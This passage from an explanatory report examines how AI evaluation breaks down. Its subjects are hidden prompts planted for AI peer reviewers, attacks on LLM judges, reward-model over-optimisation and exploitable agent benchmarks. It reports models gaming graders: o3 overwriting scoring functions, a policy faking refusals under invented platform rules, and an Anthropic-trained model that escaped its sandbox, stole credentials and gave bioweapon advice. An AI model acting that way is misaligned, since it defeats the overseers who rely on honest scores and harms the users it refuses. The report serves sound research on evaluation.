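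Conferences and publishers have responded to hidden prompts with bans, rejections and retractions. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called such prompts scientific misconduct in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). It compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to take it. An author told the Blog of the APA (*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, 2025) that a major conference had rejected a paper before review because of a hidden prompt, although the conference's policies didn't explicitly forbid one.

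Screening has missed some hidden prompts. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that prompts for AI reviewers had reached published papers. The same week, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*, in Tomorrow's Publisher, reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics paper whose authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions. The practice has also spread to the courts. In August 2026, Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt described a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings and hid more after the court found out.

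Conference organisers have also used hidden instructions. For ICML 2026, they added text to every submission telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The check probably missed many others, since copying a review out of a chatbot and editing it can remove the phrases. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in a survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model.

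The organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline are some of the best recent evidence that leading models follow instructions in the documents they read. Most of the models complied more than 80% of the time. However, the request to add an odd phrase to a review was harmless, and a model that complied might still refuse to inflate a score.

The NeurIPS conference planted similar prompts in 2026. One reviewer told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the hidden text (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

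### How far better judges and filters help

Defenders of LLM judges can reasonably argue that developers will fix these early flaws. When Li, Xu and colleagues tried standard attacks on PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba, the scores barely moved in their example. But a more elaborate attack, tailored to the service, moved its overall score for the same flawed answer between about 4 and 8 out of 10. The researchers tested only one answer this way, so they can't say how often the attack would work.

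Simple precautions did little in the wider tests. With no defence, attacks on translation judges succeeded about 60% of the time. Marking where the answer begins and ends, warning the judge about manipulation, and repeating the instructions after the answer all left the success rate at 61% to 64%. Screening for attacks with a second language model reduced it to 27% but also blocked a third of honest answers. The most effective defence, which breaks the text into different fragments before the judge processes it, reduced the rate to 17% but badly distorted the judge's normal scores. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew which defence was in place.

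Filters also catch only text with features they are built to detect. Li, Wu and Liu ran an automated search for short strings that judges would accept in place of an answer, then removed every string with special symbols, formatting markers or words associated with a verdict. This cut the false positive rate of a judge called Omni-Judge from 30% to 1%. For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98% to 95%, because that judge also accepted ordinary words.

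Rewording is harder still to filter, because it adds no hidden instruction to find and looks like normal editing. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had software rephrase papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and raised scores by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

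Retraining has worked better. When Li, Wu and Liu added their strings to the end of a wrong solution, which is more realistic than submitting a string alone, Master-RM never approved the result, while Omni-Judge approved it 58% of the time. When a string replaced the whole answer, Master-RM's false positive rate was between 2% and 10%, depending on the questions. That is higher than the near-zero rates in the original study, but Li, Wu and Liu counted a question as a failure if any string in a large pool worked. They also retrained Qwen3-30B on such strings, which prevented the kind of training collapse that had first exposed the problem.

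These results depend heavily on the set-up. In the original study, Omni-Judge approved a blank space on 49% of high-school maths questions. In the newer one, the ten original empty responses together fooled it on only 0.01% of questions in the same benchmark. The teams may have used different prompts, and the newer study counts only questions on which the judge had correctly rejected an ordinary wrong answer.

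Master-RM has also faced an easier test than a determined attacker would give it, because the strings came from searches against other models rather than Master-RM itself. Testing with borrowed strings can understate a grader's vulnerability. Such strings fooled General-Verifier less than 4% of the time, but a different type of attack reached 32% on high-school maths. Both studies of Master-RM also used questions with a reference answer. A safety judge usually has no such answer, so Master-RM's low error rates are little evidence of whether a harmful response could manipulate a safety judge into passing it.

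## What happens to a score when models are trained on it

The near-empty answers that many judges wrongly accepted first appeared in a training run, where no one was trying to attack the judge. Training can expose flaws in any grader this way, including one that did well when people checked it.

### From human preferences to a training signal

The choices that a reward model learns from usually come from people, but sometimes from another AI model. A formula turns its scores for two answers into a predicted preference. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the predicted chance that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

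$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}},$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. If answer A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 0, the model predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 88% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 to all three scores would change nothing.

During training, each recorded choice produces a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which is 0.31 if the answer people chose scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reducing the average penalty over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

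The finished reward model can score a policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use the scores. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. An LLM judge can replace the reward model in either method.

### The step nobody checks

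Developers test a grader on existing outputs, then use it to train a policy that will produce different ones. They assume the grader will be about as accurate on the new outputs as on the old. But training favours whatever scores highly, including outputs that score highly by mistake.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that wrongly earns them the top score, and the grader is right about all the others. The grader is then 99% accurate on randomly chosen answers. If the model writes 100 answers and the grader picks the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case a flawed answer will win. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because each round of training makes flawed answers more common in the next.

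The same problem undermines corrections for a judge's known errors. In the invented example, the judge detected 12 of the first model's 50 harmful answers, and training against that judge reduced the reported rate to 0.2%, or 2 flagged answers in 1,000. A correction that assumes the judge still detects about a quarter of harmful answers would estimate that about 8 of the new answers are harmful. But training may have removed only the kinds of harmful answer that the judge could detect. If the 38 it missed all remain, the true rate is 3.8%, and the 2 flagged answers are false positives.

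*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes over-optimisation as the point where the reward model's score keeps improving while actual quality gets worse.

### The over-optimisation law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how quality rises and then falls as optimisation against a reward model increases. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and validate smaller reward models, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the large one scored the results.

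They measured how far a policy had moved with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. It is zero when the policy is identical to the starting model. For best-of-n selection it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, true quality relative to the starting model follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the grader's errors reduce that improvement. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, quality peaks at 5 when $d = 10$ and returns to zero when $d = 20$. Someone watching only the smaller reward model's score would see it keep rising.

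These numbers show the shape of the curve, but their scale is unrealistic. Reaching $d = 10$ would mean choosing the best of about $10^{44}$ answers to each prompt. The largest run in the study used 60,000 answers, which gives a $d$ of about 3.2. That run was a good test of the formula because the team had chosen the formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 answers.

Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, except very close to the start. It also moves a policy much further for the same improvement, so the same value of $d$ does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

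Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike anything the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and keeps doing so even when the extra words no longer help. Random noise in the grader cannot explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any rise in the score is real, so quality improves more slowly than the score but never drops.

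Larger reward models and more preference data both improved the results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, but this does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

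Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models could actively manipulate a grader, which theirs were too weak to do.

### A policy that fooled its gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated this kind of experiment with modern LLM judges. They wanted to know whether training with a judge that reasons before giving a verdict produces better models than training with one that answers immediately.

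Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these examples to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Judges without reasoning learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's.

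The team used these judges to train three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, a policy wrote eight answers, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. The gold standard then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold standard before policy training (100 is perfect) and what happened to the policies trained with it.

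| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
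| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The agreement scores do not predict the outcome. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly better than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained on it ended up openly reward hacking. Adding rubrics written by the gold standard gave it the best agreement in the table, and the policies still hacked it. In all six rows, the policies learned to earn high scores from the judge that trained them, so a developer watching only those scores would have concluded that training had succeeded every time.

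When the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks, even though the last two rows look like successes by the gold standard's measure too. For example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy responded with a refusal claiming that platform rules prohibited writing text, followed by a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold standard accepted all of this as a correct refusal. The policy used the same strategy consistently across the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

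The judges already had instructions to mark down any answer crafted to win a high score. The team rewrote the instructions several times, eventually targeting this trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

The small judge had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, which may be why the text that misled one also misled the other. A Qwen3-4B judge without that training produced only limited improvement in the gold standard's scores.

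### What a second judge adds

Evaluators often use a second judge to confirm the first one's result. Liu and colleagues tried this with Arena-Hard, which uses a different format and different prompts, and has GPT-4.1 compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

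A second Llama policy scored even higher, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its judge, an 8B reasoning model, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy inserted false end-of-text markers and made up extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and penalise the other answer for missing them. The benchmark's usual correction for length and formatting lowered the scores (creative writing fell from 99.2% to 90.8%, for example) but did not expose the trick.

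Agreement between judges is weaker evidence once a model has been trained against one of them. Two judges may share a weakness that affects only one ordinary answer in a thousand, so their agreement on ordinary answers is useful evidence. Training against one of them can make the model give mostly answers that trigger the weakness, and then both judges are wrong almost every time. In this case, a developer could have cited agreement between the judge used in training, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

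It is unclear how far this generalises. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Both larger judges were OpenAI models from 2025. Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, might have detected the trick, but the team used only GPT-4.1 because its results were easier to reproduce.

A person reading a few of the first policy's answers would have noticed the problem immediately, because each one refused a harmless request. Other kinds of reward hacking are harder for people to see.

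### Training can mislead human graders too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used questions about long passages and programming problems, both with known correct answers. They trained one question-answering model with a task-specific reward model and another with a general one built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

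The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, but the models were correct barely more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's false positive rate rose from 41% to 65% with the task-specific reward model, from 47% to 70% with the general one, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

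The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on their own tests, usually three to five. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, even though its training had not used them.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort does not explain the results. Time pressure may explain some of them, because people had three minutes to answer a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, which most readers would need about 15 minutes to read. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old. The study is good evidence that hurried human checks can fail in the same direction as a reward model, but not that careful ones do.

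In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Whether benchmarks can predict which graders will fail

Several benchmarks are meant to help developers learn before training which reward models are safe to use. RewardBench 2 shows a reward model four answers to a prompt and, for most prompts, checks whether it gives the one correct answer the highest score. Malik and colleagues compared its results with what happened when people used the reward models.

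When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers (best-of-n selection), their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The benchmark was less useful for reinforcement learning, where the team tried 17 reward models and the scores did little more than identify the poor ones. Reward models with scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some top scorers did badly because they started from a different model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

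This contrast probably arises partly because best-of-16 selection only picks among answers the starting model already gives, while reinforcement learning can move the policy far from them. Even the reinforcement learning results may overstate performance, because the team reported the best checkpoint from its runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would count as a success.

More recent studies are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that did better on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted policy quality much better. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores were within one point on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same kind of policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests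 of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score on those tests collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's higher benchmark score did not guarantee a better policy, and that its vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

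A reward model's average accuracy can hide the few mistakes that a policy trained on it will exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic measures of a reward model predict training results better than average accuracy does, and suggests leaderboards designed to find weaknesses.

### Models that learn to aim at the grader

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on tests that played no part in its training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic experiment in which they trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 of its real training environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them). They knew the model could cheat in all 80. They regard the result as a plausible picture of what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent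 cheating.

A model that learned to cheat in training went on to do worse things in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

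But when a test had no obvious grader, and no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved. Its developers found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. A good result on those tests would be a misleading guide to what the model does when a score is at stake, even though it described the model's answers accurately. The team chose the experiment's environments because they were exploitable, so the results cannot show how common this behaviour is in normal training. The researchers also found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand.

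An ordinary training run provides some evidence of a milder version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at improving capabilities. The team, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If the first copy then used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points would measure how much the model favored the grader's supposed wishes.

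This gap tended to widen as the o3 run went on. Later checkpoints were also more likely to base their honesty on what they believed the grader wanted. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. Which set of documents the model had read strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept the promise, but made little difference for an early checkpoint.

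The measurement seems to detect what it should. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently.

### How well the remedies work

The most common precaution is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the policy was no better with the penalty than without it. They cautioned that the result might depend on their settings, but Liu and colleagues found something similar four years later. They tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B judge, and reward hacking appeared with all of them.

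Stopping training early can work if developers know when quality has peaked. They cannot learn this from the grader used in training, so they need to check quality during training with a more trustworthy measure. In the experiment with reasoning judges, developers would have continued training even if they had relied on the gold standard.

A larger grader usually delays hacking. Among Liu's judges without reasoning, the bigger ones generally took longer to hack and led to a higher peak, but none prevented the collapse. Correcting for a known bias can also fail to help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, penalising length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

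Developers can also use an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends this as practical but gives no figures for its effect. In the work on manipulation described earlier, a committee of seven judges reduced the success of handmade attacks, but training against a committee is a harder test because the policy gets thousands of attempts to find an output that every judge scores highly. An ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably have missed the Llama policies' tricks.

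Retraining the grader on the policy's latest outputs addresses the cause more directly, because it makes the grader familiar with those outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise quality from about 3.1 to 7.3. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the rounds do not interfere with each other. It also depends on the new labels being correct, and the people in Wen's study would have approved many of the outputs that most needed correcting.

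Qi and colleagues recommend searching the environments for exploits before training and monitoring the model during it. They expect some cheating to get through anyway, so they also suggest inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed, in the hope that it will not learn to cheat more generally. They expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve.

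## Whether the test machinery measures the task

Testers can use an ordinary program for grading instead of a reward model or LLM judge. When a program grades a model's code by running it against a set of tests, long answers and flattery don't raise the score, so people tend to trust this kind of grading the most. But someone has to write the tests, store the correct answers and set up the computer on which the model works, and a mistake in any of these can change the score.

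Such mistakes are more common in tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or command line to carry out a task over many steps. Agents produce code, files and changes to a system, which are harder to check than a short answer. They also often run on the same machine as the program that grades them.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability the testers want to measure. The grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. The team turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed the first condition, seven failed the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table gives an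 example for each part of the machinery, including one from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark the team helped to revise.

| Part | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | In τ-bench, the correct outcome of many airline tasks is to change nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| Tests | KernelBench tries code on data of only one shape and layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
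| Parser that reads the answer | WebArena ignores irrelevant text around a correct answer, and its LLM judge accepts some empty ones | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| Sandbox (the closed environment for the agent) | OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, which changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| Starting permissions | SWE-Lancer lets agents overwrite its test files | An agent can score 100% without completing any task |
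| Separation of workspace and scoring | In CVE-Bench, agents could contact a server directly that they had to make a website contact | Success rates fell 10% after a fix |

The OSWorld figure is probably an upper bound. Thirteen of the 46 tasks is 28%, so the score was 28 percentage points too low only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

### Tests that pass wrong work

KernelBench asks models to write fast code for graphics chips. It runs the code on random data and compares the output with that of a correct program. The data was always arranged the same way, so code that worked only for that arrangement could pass. Zhu and colleagues found the 31-point error by re-examining code from one earlier project, and the error might be larger or smaller for code from other models.

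CVE-Bench counted one kind of database attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not run it. This error raised scores by 32.5 points.

The best-known benchmark with this fault is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and the grader runs the project's tests on it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which wrong patches passed the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%). They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect as a result.

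An invented benchmark of 500 tasks shows how so few faulty tasks can matter. The tests for 30 tasks (6%) accept wrong answers. Model A passes 350 tasks (70%) and model B passes 360 (72%). If the faulty tests accept any answer, both models passed all 30 of those tasks. On the other 470, A passed 320 (68.1%) and B passed 330 (70.2%), so both scores drop and B keeps its lead.

Faulty tests usually accept only some wrong answers, so one model can benefit more than the other. If 5 of A's 350 passes and 20 of B's 360 are wrong, A solved 345 tasks and B solved 340. The order reverses whenever B has over 10 more wrong passes than A. In the extreme cases, B's true score could be 4 points below A's or 8 points above it.

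Luck alone would rarely reverse the order. If each model gets about 30% of the faulty tasks wrong, at random, the chance that B has that many extra wrong passes is well under 1%. A reversal is much more likely if B is better at writing code that passes tests without solving the problem, perhaps because its developer trained it against similar tests.

Even with perfect tests, model B's two-point lead over model A on 500 tasks is weak evidence that B is better. Suppose the models get different results on 50 tasks, with B passing 30 and A passing the other 20. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

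### Tests that fail right work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the newer benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

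In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

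OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. So most of the apparent room for improvement may have been in tasks that a good programmer could fail.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 such tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google, as well as its own, to reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions from memory, though it published only examples and no overall rate. When a test demands something that the description leaves out, a model that has seen the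 original solution has an advantage over an equally good programmer that hasn't.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, accepts the criticism of the old benchmark but disputes the choice of replacement.

Tests that reject correct solutions are easy to confuse with tests that accept incorrect ones. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's audit as evidence of tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but the audit found tests that rejected correct solutions. Anyone trying to correct a score needs to know which fault is present, because rejecting correct solutions makes the score too low and accepting incorrect ones makes it too high.

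### Scores obtained without doing the task

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Many of the tasks involve requests that an airline should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent that did nothing got credit for refusing these requests, even though it never read the rules.

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack to look for such opportunities systematically. In this tool, an AI coding agent studies a benchmark's software, lists its weaknesses and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. To keep the results realistic, the agent must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a test.

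BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in an environment that the submitted patch can alter, and a nine-line file was enough to make almost every test report a pass. As in this case, the most damaging flaws occurred where the agent and the grader shared an environment or the grader relied on information that the agent could change. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, but the high scores are better evidence because many of the flaws affect only one task and some may be impossible to exploit on their own.

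The team then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. Those four had already separated the agent from the grader well. After up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Both the attacks and the repairs used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a stronger or different attacker might still find exploits.

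An exploitable benchmark can still produce valid scores if models don't exploit it, but some do. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original solutions from the project's stored history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described more elaborate cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In a task that rewarded fast code, OpenAI's o3 found and returned the answer the grader had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always gave a perfect score. METR had designed its tasks to resist cheating and had tried them on people and AI agents.

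The rate of cheating depended heavily on the tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in at least about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model with different software.

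o3 did not seem to misunderstand what users wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When the instructions presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. An outside replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, found cheating in 10 of 10 runs on one task, but in only 3 of 10 after a change that gave the model more context. The author relied on an LLM judge to identify cheating, and ten runs is a small sample.

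METR removes successful cheating from its published scores, but it has to notice the cheating first. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, it compared two ways of finding suspicious runs: checking unusually high scores and having a language model read the records. Together the two methods found five cases, but only two of those were found by both. A benchmark that nobody reviews this way would count every successful exploit as a solved task.

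Cheating is easier to measure if honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses altered coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. For example, no program can satisfy both an instruction to return a list in ascending order and a test that requires descending order. The pass rate is then the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge what the model intended. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. These rates don't show how often a model would cheat on a task that it could solve honestly.

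The problem persists in more recent models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, some unrelated to coding, where they could exploit the instructions or scoring. Every leading model tested did so, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates.

Benchmark designers can remove many of these opportunities by keeping the grader out of the agent's reach. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark, built using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. After early trials exposed shortcuts, the researchers hid the final test data from the agent and had a second agent do the scoring with the benchmark's standard program. A third agent searches the records for cheating, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human ones. These measures make the result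 harder to fake, but it now depends partly on an AI judge.

### Setup errors by expert evaluators

Specialists in AI security make mistakes in their test machinery too. In November 2026, the head of Irregular, which runs security tests on AI models, said a setup error had given models internet access during some of its evaluations. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the company had not configured the controls that should have isolated the tests, and that it fixed the problem the same day.

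A month later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, disclosed an error in its hardest hacking test. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to show whether a model can break in when the designers haven't deliberately left a way to do so.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 attempts it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. But a setup error had given the models more initial access to the network than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head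 start, and adds that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders.

Because the institute disclosed the error, readers can work out which conclusions still hold. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the access alone was not enough to break in, and the newer models are much better at this. It is less clear how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate above about 74%, by the usual 95% interval, but only for the network as the institute set it up. The rate with less access could be the same or much lower, and the institute would have to correct the error and rerun the test to find out.

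The interrupted run matters less. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's result only from 100% to 92%.

Because of the disclosure, the starting access is a known limitation rather than a trust assumption, at least for people who read past the abstract of the institute's paper. The abstract doesn't mention the setup error, though it and the introduction to the institute's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both warn that the models' safeguards were off.

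## Whether the grader's errors are independent of the graded model

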